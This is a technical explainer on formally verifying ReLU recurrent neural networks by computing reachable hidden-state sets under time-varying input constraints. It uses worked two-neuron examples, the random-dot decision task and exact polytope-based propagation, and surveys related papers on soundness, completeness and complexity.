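# Verifying recurrent neural networks by computing reachable hidden states under time-varying input constraints

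## Recurrent networks, reachable sets and what a proof requires

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The output at any step therefore depends on the current input and, through the hidden state, on every earlier input. Engineers use these networks for speech recognition and trajectory prediction. In *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) use them to model physical plants so that engineers can base controllers on the models. Neuroscientists also use recurrent networks. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues study networks of the kind that learn the same decision-making tasks as human and animal subjects.

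Verifying a recurrent network means proving that no input sequence within stated limits leads to a forbidden output. A speaker-recognition network, for instance, should identify the same speaker when every number in its input shifts by at most 0.01. Reachability analysis takes the set of inputs allowed at each step, computes the set of all hidden states the network could then be in, and checks whether any of them produces a forbidden output.

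### The network and its reachable sets

The simplest case has a single recurrent layer and the activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which acts on each neuron separately. At step t the network computes

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

o_t = f(W_o h_t + b_o)

where x_t is the input, h_t the hidden state and o_t the output. The matrices W_h, W_x and W_o and the vectors b and b_o are fixed once training ends, and the same ones apply at every step. The output function f may be another ReLU or simply the identity. The starting state h_0 is usually the zero vector.

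Bollig (2026) works with this class, also known as Elman networks, in *Verification of Neural Networks*. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) stack several such layers, each with its own hidden state and each taking its input from the layer below. LSTM and GRU networks add gates, which are learned factors that regulate how much of each signal passes. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built separate bounds for this kind of non-linear update.

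Now replace the single input x_t by a set X_t, the input constraint at step t. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, let X_t contain every vector whose entries all lie within ε of a reference input. The reachable set H_t, meaning all hidden states the network can produce at step t, then follows from the one before it:

H_t = ReLU(W_h H_(t−1) ⊕ W_x X_t + b)

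The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each of two sets. One step maps the old states through W_h and the allowed inputs through W_x, adds every member of one image to every member of the other, shifts the result by b, and sets negative coordinates to zero. The recursion begins with H_0 = {h_0}, and the reachable outputs at step t are O_t = f(W_o H_t + b_o). The set X_t can change from step to step, so in a task with distinct phases (runs of steps that share one input constraint), X_t changes when the phase does.

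The Minkowski sum is exact if the inputs at different steps are independent, because every state in H_(t−1) can then occur with every input in X_t. If a joint constraint links the steps, such as a lower limit on the average input, the sum also includes combinations of states and inputs that never occur together, and the computed H_t is too large.

### Why running the network is not enough

An approach that takes less computation is to run the network on many allowed input sequences and check the outputs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the systematic version of this approach falsification. A falsifier searches for an input that violates the specification, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that no such input exists. Model checking, by contrast, explores every execution of a discrete model and ends with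 either a confirmation or a counterexample. A recurrent network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many executions, so a verifier cannot check them one by one and instead works with sets of hidden states.

Dense sampling is also infeasible. Tran and colleagues tested speaker-recognition networks that take a vector of 40 numbers at each step. Over 15 steps the input has 600 numbers, so testing every combination of their smallest and largest values would take 2^600 runs, more than 10^180. Even those runs would not be a proof, because a ReLU network's output can be largest at an input between those extremes.

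Failures can also hide in a small part of the input set. For one of their 25 reference inputs, Tran and colleagues computed the exact outputs of a small network after 15 steps as a union of 128 sets, and just one of the 128 contained a misclassification. (The sets differ in size, so this is not a failure rate of 1 in 128. It could be far lower.)

### What an overlap with the unsafe set proves

The unsafe set contains the forbidden outputs, usually described by linear inequalities such as "another speaker's score is at least the correct speaker's score". The verifier intersects the unsafe set with the computed output set. The conclusion it can draw depends on how the computed set relates to the true one.

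If the computed set is exact, both answers are conclusive. An empty intersection proves the property at that step. A non-empty one means that some allowed input sequence produces a forbidden output, and running the network on that sequence will confirm it.

Most practical methods instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. An empty intersection is still a proof, because the larger set includes every reachable state. But an overlap may consist only of states that no real input sequence reaches. Tran and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns "not robust" for an overlap with the exact set and "unknown" for an overlap with an over-approximation. Testing has the opposite weakness, because a finite sample of runs gives a subset of the reachable set, which can establish an overlap but cannot rule one out.

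A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. Even a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, so the interesting comparison between sound methods is how often they reach a verdict. Computing with exact sets makes a method both sound and complete, while over-approximation keeps soundness but gives up completeness.

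A proof also has to fix the horizon, the number of steps over which the property is checked, and specify which of those steps it covers. When the property concerns only the label at the last step, as in the experiments of Tran and colleagues, a verdict at one horizon does not transfer to a longer or shorter one. For one reference input, their small network failed at 5 steps but passed at 10, 15 and 20. For another, it passed at 5, failed at 10, and passed again at 15 and 20.

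Complete verification is computationally hard. With a fixed horizon, one can copy the network once per step to get an equivalent feed-forward network, a construction known as unrolling. Bollig shows that reachability for feed-forward ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all instances in polynomial time. The ReLUs make the problem hard, since with only the identity as activation function it becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The hardness proof turns logical formulas into networks. A clause of three true-or-false values becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − r_1 − r_2 − r_3), which equals 0 when all three values are 0 and equals 1 otherwise, so the network can reach a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution.

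Bollig proves that when sequences can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden neurons, whether some finite input sequence pushes the output past a threshold. The proof uses a network whose hidden state holds the probabilities of being in each state of a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves at random between finitely many states as it reads letters. It is undecidable whether some string makes such a machine accept with sufficient probability, so the question about the network is undecidable too. Proofs over unlimited horizons exist for particular networks, but no method can be sound and complete for all of them.

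### Bounding one step: intervals and triangles

The affine part of the recursion, W_h h + W_x x + b, is easy to handle because it maps simple sets to simple sets. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, whose effect depends on the range of its input, the pre-activation z.

Interval arithmetic gives this range quickly. It computes an upper bound u on z by using, in the weighted sum, the upper end of each incoming quantity with a positive weight and the lower end of each with a negative weight. The lower bound l uses the opposite ends. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active throughout the range and passes z on unchanged; if u ≤ 0, it is inactive and outputs zero. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and it is linear on the set in question. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph has a kink inside the range.

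A network with two neurons and one input makes this concrete. Take

W_h = [0.1 0.2; 0.3 −0.4], W_x = [0.2; −0.1], b = [−0.2; 0.5]

with semicolons separating the rows. Suppose that after some step the hidden state (h_1, h_2), already past its ReLUs, lies in [0.1, 0.2] × [1.0, 1.2], and that the next input x may be anything in [−1, 1]. The pre-activations are

z_1 = 0.1 h_1 + 0.2 h_2 + 0.2 x − 0.2

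z_2 = 0.3 h_1 − 0.4 h_2 − 0.1 x + 0.5

For z_1, the lower bound is 0.01 + 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.19 and the upper bound is 0.02 + 0.24 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.26. For z_2, the lower bound is 0.03 − 0.48 − 0.10 + 0.50 = −0.05 and the upper bound is 0.06 − 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.26. Zero lies strictly inside both intervals, so both ReLUs are unstable.

One can treat an unstable ReLU exactly, by splitting the set at z = 0 and handling the two parts separately. Or one can avoid the split and enclose the kinked graph in the smallest convex set that contains it between l and u. This is the triangle relaxation. It replaces the equation y = ReLU(z) by three inequalities:

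y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). For neuron 1 it is y ≤ 0.578(z + 0.19), so at z = 0, where the true output is 0, the relaxation allows any output up to 0.11. For neuron 2, whose interval barely extends below zero, the gap at z = 0 is only 0.042.

The choice of bound matters once there is a property to prove. Suppose the forbidden states are those with h_1 + h_2 ≥ 0.4 after this step. Interval arithmetic puts each neuron in [0, 0.26], so the sum might be as large as 0.52 and the verdict is "unknown". But neuron 1 reaches 0.26 only when the step starts from h_1 = 0.2 and h_2 = 1.2 with x = 1, which gives z_2 = −0.02, so neuron 2 outputs zero. Each interval is tight on its own, but interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same h_1, h_2 and x.

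The triangle inequalities are linear, so a verifier can keep z_1 and z_2 as expressions in those shared variables and maximize h_1 + h_2 by linear programming. This gives a maximum of about 0.33, which is below the limit of 0.4 and so proves the property. The true maximum is 0.28. When both neurons are active, the new sum equals 0.4 h_1 − 0.2 h_2 + 0.1 x + 0.3, where h_1 and h_2 are the old state values, and this never exceeds 0.28. If the limit were 0.3, the network would still be safe, but the triangle relaxation could not prove it.

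### Two difficulties that come with repetition

All of this also applies to feed-forward networks. A recurrent network repeats the step, which causes different problems for exact and approximate methods.

The computation an exact method needs grows with the number of sets it has to track. Each unstable ReLU can split a set in two, so a layer of n neurons can turn one set into up to 2^n, and each of those can split again at the next step. Tran and colleagues show that, in the worst case, there are 2^(Tn+p) output sets after T steps, where p is the number of output neurons. With two hidden neurons and 20 steps, representing the hidden states alone could take 2^40 sets, about a trillion.

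Real networks usually stay well below this because many ReLUs are stable on many of the pieces, but the number of sets varies widely between inputs. In the exact analysis of the small network, ten of the 25 reference inputs still gave a single output set at 20 steps. For the worst input, the number of sets grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step, from 3 at 5 steps to 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, while the running time rose from 0.05 seconds to more than six minutes.

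Approximate methods avoid the splitting but lose accuracy, because W_h carries any overestimate from one step into the next. Suppose the two-neuron example continues with interval arithmetic and a second input in [−1, 1]. The box [0, 0.26] × [0, 0.26] includes the unreachable state (0.26, 0.26), which gives neuron 1 an upper bound of 0.026 + 0.052 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.078. The largest value that any actual pair of inputs can produce is 0.052, so the bound is already 50% too high after two steps.

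Whether such errors die out or grow depends on the weights. Interval arithmetic multiplies the widths of the state intervals by the absolute values of the entries of W_h, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. In the example, those absolute values add up to 0.3 in one row and 0.7 in the other, so an old error shrinks at every step, though each step adds a new one. If W_h instead rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, with fixed inputs and both neurons always active, the true set of states contracts to about an eighth of its diameter over 20 steps. Over the same steps, an interval box that starts with equal sides becomes about 124 times as wide.

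Zhang and Xu find a problem with each of the two established approaches to verifying recurrent networks. Unrolling scales poorly because the network being analysed grows with every step. Invariant inference, which looks for a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave, avoids that growth, but accumulated over-approximation can make its result inconclusive.

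## Writing down input constraints that change over time

Many useful input constraints restrict the input at each step independently, so one set X_t per step describes them exactly, even if the sets change sharply between phases. Joint constraints link inputs at different steps, so a verifier must track extra information alongside the hidden state to propagate them exactly one step at a time.

### A ball around each recorded input

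Robustness proofs usually start from a recorded sequence and allow a small error at every step. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) lets the input at each step be any vector within ℓ_p distance ε of the recorded one. For p = ∞, the distance is the largest absolute change in any entry, so the allowed set is the box that Tran and colleagues use. For p = 2, the distance is Euclidean and the set is a ball. For p = 1, the distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

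The choice of norm affects the bounds. The largest value of a linear function w·x over a ball around x̂ is

w·x̂ + ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the error can add at most 0.7 for p = ∞, 0.5 for p = 2 and 0.4 for p = 1. Because the balls at different steps are independent, Lin and Hong can bound a linear function of the whole sequence by adding one such term per step.

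Assuming that input errors are independent across time steps can be pessimistic. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a tutorial for NNV, the toolbox in which Tran and colleagues implemented their method, repeats one input vector at every step and perturbs each copy separately by up to 0.01. If the real error comes from a miscalibrated sensor that adds the same offset every time, consecutive inputs are identical, whereas independent errors let them differ by up to 0.02 in each entry. A proof for independent errors still covers the constant offset, but a counterexample may depend on errors that this sensor cannot make.

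The constraint can also include the sequence length. NNV3, the latest version described in the tutorial, accepts a range of lengths and takes the union of the reachable sets over all of them. If that union avoids the unsafe set, the proof holds for every length in the range.

The input sets at different steps need not be similar. In one experiment in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), an LSTM reads 3 to 10 words and has to report whether the first and last are the same. Those two words are fixed, but an attacker may replace each word between them with any word in the vocabulary. After training designed to make certification easier, the network's answers were certified correct on all 1,000 test sequences, so it had learned to retain the first word regardless of the words in between.

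### Phases in the random-dot task

The networks that Zhang and colleagues verify perform the random-dot motion task, which neuroscientists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence. A human or animal subject looks at a cross in the centre of a screen, then watches dots that move in random directions but drift left or right on average. The subject reports the drift direction by looking at a target on that side.

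In the network's version, the input x_t consists of two numbers, the evidence e_t and a response cue c_t. The output o_t represents the horizontal position of the eye. A trial takes 110 steps:

| Phase | Steps | Evidence e_t | Cue c_t | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 1–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulus | 11–60 | varies | 0 | 0 |
| Response | 61–110 | 0 | 1 | 1 or −1 |

During training, the evidence at each stimulus step is a random sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. Its mean is positive for one direction of motion and negative for the other, and a mean near zero makes the trial hard. Since a normal distribution has no largest or smallest value, no bounded set contains every sequence the task could produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the evidence to a range [a, b], which gives these input sets:

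X_t = {(0, 0)} for t = 1, …, 10

X_t = [a, b] × {0} for t = 11, …, 60

X_t = {(0, 1)} for t = 61, …, 110

Only 50 of the 220 input numbers vary. The fixation inputs are constant, so running the network once gives its only possible hidden state at step 10, and the set computation can start there. In the response phase, each X_t is a single point, so the input moves the set of hidden states without adding uncertainty.

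The ranges come from the mean values used in training. For a positive mean m, the evidence lies between m/2^δ and m·2^δ, where δ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. The ranges for negative means are mirror images. For example, m = 0.512 and δ = 0.5 give a range of about [0.36, 0.72]. All 30 ranges lie on one side of zero.

Random trials therefore rarely satisfy the constraint. For the largest mean, 1.024, the widest range runs from about 0.63 to 1.66. All 50 samples of a random trial with that mean fall inside this range only about 0.3% of the time, and the chance is far smaller for weaker stimuli. A proof over these ranges covers only trials with unusually consistent evidence, so it gives little information about how often the network is right on ordinary noisy trials.

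To turn outputs into decisions, Zhang and colleagues define a choice function over the last r outputs, with r = 10. The network chooses 1 if all of them are at least 0.5 and −1 if all are at most −0.5. Otherwise it makes no decision, which the function records as 0. (The index range in their formula, from n − r to n, actually contains r + 1 outputs. A verifier has to settle such details, because ten outputs and eleven outputs give different properties.)

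Their first property concerns consistent evidence. If e_t is above a positive threshold θ at every stimulus step, the network must choose 1, and if e_t is below a negative threshold at every stimulus step, it must choose −1. Each half constrains each input separately, so the sets X_t can express it directly once the evidence also has an upper bound in the positive case and a lower bound in the negative case.

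### One exceptional step

The second property adds a single opposing spike. The evidence is strongly negative at one stimulus step j and above θ at the other 49, and the network must still choose 1. A mirror-image version has a positive spike among negative evidence. The property bears on whether subjects decide by adding up evidence over time, as classical theories hold, or whether one strong sample can trigger a choice by itself, as some alternative accounts propose.

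The formal property is stricter than the question of whether the spike triggers the opposite choice, because the property also fails if the spike leaves the network undecided. To test only for the opposite choice, one would forbid −1 and accept both 1 and 0.

For a fixed j, the spike changes only the set X_j, and step-by-step propagation works as before. If the spike may come at any stimulus step, the allowed sequences form a union of 50 cases. Replacing every X_t with a set that permits both ordinary evidence and a spike would be sound but far too loose, since it would also allow 50 spikes in a row. Zhang and colleagues analyze positions 1 to 4 separately.

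One pass can cover all positions if the verifier tracks whether the spike has already happened. Let A_t be the hidden states reachable without a spike so far and B_t those reachable after exactly one. Write F(H, X) for one step of the recursion from hidden states H with inputs X, N for the ordinary inputs and S for the spike inputs. During the stimulus phase,

A_t = F(A_(t−1), N)

B_t = F(B_(t−1), N) ∪ F(A_(t−1), S)

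At the end of the phase, B_t contains the outcomes for all 50 positions. The verifier computes the spike-free beginnings only once, but the union may still consist of very many sets.

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) compares noise in one sensor or all sensors, at one time step or every time step. The networks are convolutional, not recurrent, but they read sensor series, so the same input constraints apply. For a network that estimates a battery's charge from five quantities over 30 steps, the four combinations change 1, 5, 30 or 150 input values.

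With 2.5% noise on all five quantities, the analysis took an average of 0.8 seconds when only the last step was noisy and 59 seconds when every step was, but the robustness scores were the same. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step influences the output most. If so, a single noisy step at the end can do as much damage as noise at every step, and a network that tolerates an early spike may not tolerate a late one.

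### Joint constraints and the running sum

Zhang and colleagues also state a version of the first property that uses average evidence. If the mean of e_t over the stimulus phase is above θ, the network must choose 1, even if some individual samples are negative. They call this version weaker because it requires less evidence, but it is harder for the network to satisfy because the network must choose correctly on many more sequences. A violation would show that the network does not simply integrate all the evidence. They tested only the version with consistent evidence.

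(Their formula divides the sum of the evidence by the number of fixation steps, 10, where an average needs the number of stimulus steps, 50. Taken literally, it would require an average of only θ/5.)

A minimum average is a joint constraint. The smallest example has two steps, with x_1 and x_2 in [−1, 1] and x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1. Since neither input can exceed 1, neither can be below 0, so each taken alone ranges over [0, 1]. But the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] contains (0, 0), which violates the constraint because its sum is 0.

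This can make a proof of safety fail. For example, a network with one neuron, h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t), starts at h_0 = 0, and h_2 ≤ 0.5 is forbidden. Under the joint constraint, both inputs are nonnegative, so h_2 = x_1 + x_2. This sum lies in [1, 2], so the network is safe. Step-by-step propagation with X_1 = X_2 = [0, 1] gives H_1 = [0, 1] and H_2 = [0, 2]. H_2 includes forbidden states, so the proof fails, even though only input pairs that break the constraint reach those states.

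Longer sequences make this worse. Suppose the evidence at each of the 50 stimulus steps lies in [−0.2, 0.6] and must average at least 0.2. Any single sample can be −0.2 because the other 49 can easily make up for it, so the range at each step is still [−0.2, 0.6]. The box formed from these ranges does not enforce the constraint on the average. It contains the sequence in which every sample is −0.2, and a network that correctly chooses −1 for that sequence would fail the check.

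The repair is to carry the running sum as an extra coordinate of the hidden state:

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

s_t = s_(t−1) + x_t, with s_0 = 0

The verifier now propagates a set of pairs (h_t, s_t) and lets each input range over its original interval. At the end of the phase, it keeps only the pairs whose s meets the limit, then discards s. If the propagation is exact, so is the result, because every pair comes from an actual input sequence and s is the sum of that sequence. In the two-step example, the condition s_2 ≥ 1 leaves h_2 in [1, 2]. For the random-dot task, e_t replaces x_t in the second equation, and the verifier applies the limit at step 60, before the response phase begins.

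The extended system needs a small adjustment to become an ordinary ReLU network, because the sum s_t can be negative and a ReLU would then set it to zero. If no input is below −1, the network can store s_t + t instead, which grows by x_t + 1 at each step and so never becomes negative. In the two-step example, the final condition changes from s_2 ≥ 1 to s_2 + 2 ≥ 3. The added neuron is always active, so it never splits a set.

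The verifier can discard pairs before the phase ends. In the example with evidence in [−0.2, 0.6], the steps remaining after k stimulus steps can add at most 0.6(50 − k), so any pair with a sum below 10 − 0.6(50 − k) can no longer reach 10. This rule removes nothing during the first 25 steps, but after 40 steps it removes every pair with a sum below 4. A property about outputs during the phase needs this early filter, because otherwise the check includes states from sequences that cannot satisfy the constraint.

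The running sum helps only if the set representation preserves the relation between h and s. Interval arithmetic doesn't preserve it. In the two-step example, it bounds h_2 in [0, 2] and s_2 in [−2, 2] separately, so cutting the second interval down to [1, 2] leaves the first unchanged. Even with exact sets, the verifier has to propagate many sequences that it will discard once the filter applies, and some of them can make extra ReLUs unstable.

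Other joint constraints need different extra coordinates. A limit on the change between consecutive inputs needs the previous input as a coordinate. A sensor with an unknown constant offset needs the offset, which stays the same at every step. Budgets that a trajectory uses up are a close parallel in control theory. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) includes a one-second landing problem in which the system may violate a constraint for a limited total time, such as 0.3 or 0.6 seconds, and plots the remaining budget along each trajectory.

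A method that keeps the inputs of all steps as separate variables can write the minimum-average constraint as a single linear inequality, so it doesn't need a running sum.

Inputs can also depend on the network's earlier outputs. In the closed-loop systems of Zhang and Xu, each output becomes the next input, so the verifier specifies only the first input set. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) places one or more recurrent networks in an environment. The environment's next state depends, with some uncertainty, on its current state and the networks' actions, and each network observes part of that state. The verifier has to track the environment's state and the hidden states together in one set, because treating them as independent would combine observations with hidden states that never occur with them.

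### Output properties over one step or several

The same distinction applies to outputs. To prove that the network always chooses 1, the verifier must show that each of the last ten outputs is at least 0.5 for every allowed input sequence. It can check one step at a time by finding the smallest value in each of the ten output sets. These minima can come from different input sequences, because no sequence may go below 0.5 at any of these steps. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues handles stepwise properties like this one, with a separate unsafe region for each step.

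A small change in the property can make it joint. Suppose the property is only that the network always decides, whether for 1 or for −1, and the set of possible outputs at each of the last ten steps is [−1, −0.6] ∪ [0.6, 1]. These sets could come from a network whose output keeps the same sign throughout, which always decides, or from one whose output changes sign at every step, which never decides. The sets do not distinguish the two networks because they do not record which outputs belong to the same sequence.

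The third property of Zhang and colleagues, which they define but do not test, has this difficulty. It concerns late changes of decision, specifically whether an input sequence can make two consecutive outputs near the end differ by more than 1. Human subjects sometimes change their minds in the random-dot task, and the training did not explicitly penalize the network for doing so. Given the output sets above, a jump of 2 looks possible even for the network that never changes sign.

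For consecutive outputs, the verifier can avoid this by examining a single transition. Both o_(t−1) and o_t are functions of h_(t−1) and x_t, so the verifier can maximize the difference between them over all hidden states in H_(t−1) and all inputs in X_t. In the response phase, x_t is fixed, so only the hidden state varies. To compare outputs more than one step apart, the verifier can carry the earlier output as an extra coordinate, like the running sum.

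The jump condition does not detect every reversed decision. An output that moves from 1 to −1 in steps of 0.2 reverses the decision without any jump above 1. The choice function would record such a trial as no decision, so the first property would detect the reversal that the third misses.

Bounds at separate steps can also be misleading about trends. For a network that predicts the remaining life of a turbine engine, Pal and colleagues check that the upper and lower bounds on the prediction fall over time. This does not prove that every prediction sequence falls. If the bounds fall from 80 and 100 at one step to 79 and 99 at the next, a single sequence could still rise from 80 to 99.

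Hosseini and colleagues write output requirements in linear temporal logic, which combines conditions on single steps with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their basic conditions are linear inequalities on the environment's state at one step. "Always" is stepwise when it applies to one basic condition, so the verifier can check each step separately. "Eventually" is generally joint, because different sequences may meet the condition at different steps, and there may be no step at which they all meet it. A limit on the jump between consecutive steps is not a basic condition, but it becomes one if the environment's state includes the previous value.

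## Exact propagation with unions of polytopes

A polytope is a bounded convex set with flat sides, such as a cube. A ReLU layer is affine on any part of a polytope where no neuron switches between active and inactive, so it maps each such part to another polytope. The image of the whole polytope is usually not convex, because the layer applies different affine maps to different parts. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) uses this to show that a ReLU layer maps a finite union of polyhedra (polytopes that may be unbounded) to another finite union of polyhedra. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to recurrent networks by storing the reachable set H_t as a list of polytopes and computing the image of each one under the next step.

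An activation pattern records which neurons are active. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives the general theorem that the solutions of a ReLU network's equations form a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern, and that the network computes a single affine function on each pattern that occurs.

### Inequalities and corners

A polytope has two standard descriptions. The inequality description lists its sides, and the polytope is the set of points y with a_i·y ≤ b_i for i = 1, …, m. The corner description lists its corners, and the polytope is the set of their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

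The lengths of the two descriptions can differ greatly. A cube in seven dimensions has 14 inequalities and 128 corners. For the polytope whose corners lie one unit from the origin in both directions along each of seven axes, it is the other way round, with 14 corners and 128 facets. (A facet is a side of the highest dimension, such as an edge of a polygon or a face of a cube.)

Zhang and colleagues need both descriptions because a step of the network involves cutting and mapping polytopes. They cut a polytope at z = 0 by adding an inequality, and map it by mapping each corner. Inequalities are awkward to map directly because the map has no inverse. It takes a pair (h, x) to a vector with fewer entries, and inactive neurons flatten the result further.

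Converting between the descriptions takes a lot of computation. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, attribute much of the earlier polytope method's inefficiency to constantly converting between them. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, state that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm is known for either direction.

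### The algorithm for one step

For each polytope P in the list for step t − 1, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues does the following:

1. Join P with the input constraint X_t. This gives a polytope of pairs (h, x), described by the inequalities of P together with those of X_t.
2. List the feasible activation patterns. A MILP solver receives the joined polytope and the layer's equations, with a two-valued variable for each ReLU, and returns every pattern that some pair (h, x) produces.
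3. Cut out one piece per feasible pattern, by adding z_i ≥ 0 for each active neuron and z_i ≤ 0 for each inactive one.
4. Find the corners of each piece and map them through the layer, with the inactive neurons set to zero. The layer is affine on the piece, so the mapped corners describe its image exactly.
5. Rebuild the inequalities of each image, so that the next step can cut it again.

H_t is the union of the images of all the pieces of all the polytopes. Polytopes preserve linear relations between coordinates, so the algorithm also works with a running sum as an extra coordinate.

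The solver saves work in step 2. The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues goes through all 2^n patterns of a layer with n neurons and gets an empty set for each infeasible one. (Their final formula for patterns with both active and inactive neurons also leaves the inactive coordinates negative. Their derivation sets these to zero, and an implementation has to do the same.)

Step 1 adds few inequalities but can add very many corners. If m input numbers vary independently, the input box has 2^m corners, so joining it with P multiplies the number of corners by 2^m. In the random-dot task only the evidence varies, so the number doubles. The speaker-recognition networks of Tran and colleagues take 40 numbers per step, so a single input box has about a trillion corners.

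### The two-neuron example, piece by piece

In the two-neuron example, the old state (h_1, h_2) lies in [0.1, 0.2] × [1.0, 1.2] and the input x in [−1, 1], so the joined polytope is a box in three dimensions. Both ReLUs are unstable on it, which leaves four candidate patterns. Solving z_1 ≤ 0 and z_2 ≤ 0 for x gives the conditions

neuron 1 inactive: x ≤ 1 − 0.5 h_1 − h_2

neuron 2 inactive: x ≥ 5 + 3 h_1 − 4 h_2

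Over the allowed states, the first right-hand side is at most −0.05 and the second is at least 0.5. For both neurons to be inactive, x would have to be at most −0.05 and at least 0.5, so no input produces that pattern. The other three are feasible. With (y_1, y_2) for the new state, they give:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | New states |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | pentagon with corners (0, 0.075), (0.15, 0), (0.25, 0), (0.22, 0.06), (0, 0.17) |
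| inactive | active | segment y_1 = 0, 0.075 ≤ y_2 ≤ 0.26 |
| active | inactive | segment y_2 = 0, 0.15 ≤ y_1 ≤ 0.26 |
| inactive | inactive | none |

The piece of the box on which both neurons are active has ten corners. Five of them map to the corners of the pentagon, four to other points on its edges and one to a point inside it. Rebuilding the inequalities gives

y_1 ≥ 0, y_2 ≥ 0, 0.15 ≤ y_1 + 2 y_2 ≤ 0.34, 2 y_1 + y_2 ≤ 0.5

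The largest value of y_1 + y_2 over the three pieces is 0.28, at the corner (0.22, 0.06). The exact method can therefore prove that the sum stays below 0.3, which the triangle relaxation could not do.

(Zhang and colleagues mark an inactive neuron with 1 and an active one with 0, so they list the feasible patterns as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Xiang and colleagues use the opposite convention, as does the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which calls the feed-forward method ExactReach.)

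Two of the three pieces are flat, with length but no area. Flat pieces are common because every inactive neuron removes a dimension. They also arise at the start of the stimulus phase. H_t then comes from a single state and one varying input number, so after k steps its pieces have at most k dimensions. QuickHull, one of the programs that Zhang and colleagues use to rebuild inequalities, has trouble with flat sets. The researchers therefore project each flat piece into a space of its own dimension, rebuild the inequalities there and map the result back.

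### How the input constraint controls the splitting

If the input constraint is instead x = 0 and everything else stays the same, the pre-activations lie in [0.01, 0.06] and [0.05, 0.16], so both neurons are always active. The set passes through as one piece, a parallelogram with corners (0.01, 0.13), (0.02, 0.16), (0.06, 0.08) and (0.05, 0.05).

The set can stay in one piece even when the input varies. By the two conditions on x, neuron 1 is active for every allowed state if x ≥ −0.05, and neuron 2 is if x ≤ 0.5, so any input range within [−0.05, 0.5] keeps the set in one piece. A constant input of x = 1 splits the set, because z_2 ranges from −0.05 to 0.06 depending on the old state. A constant input of x = −1 gives a single flat piece, because neuron 1 is always inactive and neuron 2 is always active.

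The number of pieces can therefore grow quickly in one phase and hardly at all in the next. But even though the input is constant in the response phase, the states carried over from the stimulus phase may lie on both sides of a switching point. Zhang and colleagues found that an opposing spike usually disturbs the states considerably, and that the spike property was harder to verify than the property about consistent evidence.

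Training can also reduce the splitting. Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that encourages ReLUs to be stable and obtained networks with only seven hidden neurons that still performed the task.

### Growth in the number of polytopes

At the example's second step, the input again ranges over [−1, 1]. Neuron 2 is now always active, but neuron 1 is unstable on all three pieces, so each splits in two. This gives six pieces, compared with a worst case of 16 after two steps.

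Three of the six polytopes lie on the line y_1 = 0, with y_2 in about [0.349, 0.675], [0.322, 0.570] and [0.453, 0.678]. A single segment from 0.322 to 0.678 would describe the same states, but the algorithm doesn't check for overlaps, so it carries all three forward.

Xiang and colleagues tested their feed-forward method on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. In the worst case, the method would produce 2^49 polyhedra, about 560 trillion, but the number grew only from 20 to 1,250. Because the algorithm can process the polyhedra independently, using four processor cores instead of one cut the computation time from 1,238 seconds to 705.

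Geometry explains part of the gap. At the first stimulus step, a recurrent network with seven neurons starts from one state and receives one varying input, so the joined set of states and inputs is a line segment. Each neuron switches at most once along the segment, so the seven neurons cut it into at most eight pieces, far fewer than the 128 possible patterns. With each further step, the pieces can gain a dimension, and more patterns become possible.

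Vincent and Schwager (2025), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, compute the pieces of a feed-forward network by moving from each piece to its neighbours. They put the number of pieces at 10^5 to 10^6 for networks with only a few hundred neurons, and note that no method estimates it accurately without listing the pieces. They suggest N^n as a rule of thumb for N neurons and n inputs, but this doesn't help for a long unrolled network. Seven neurons over 50 stimulus steps give N = 350 and n = 50, and 350^50 is even larger than the 2^350 conceivable patterns.

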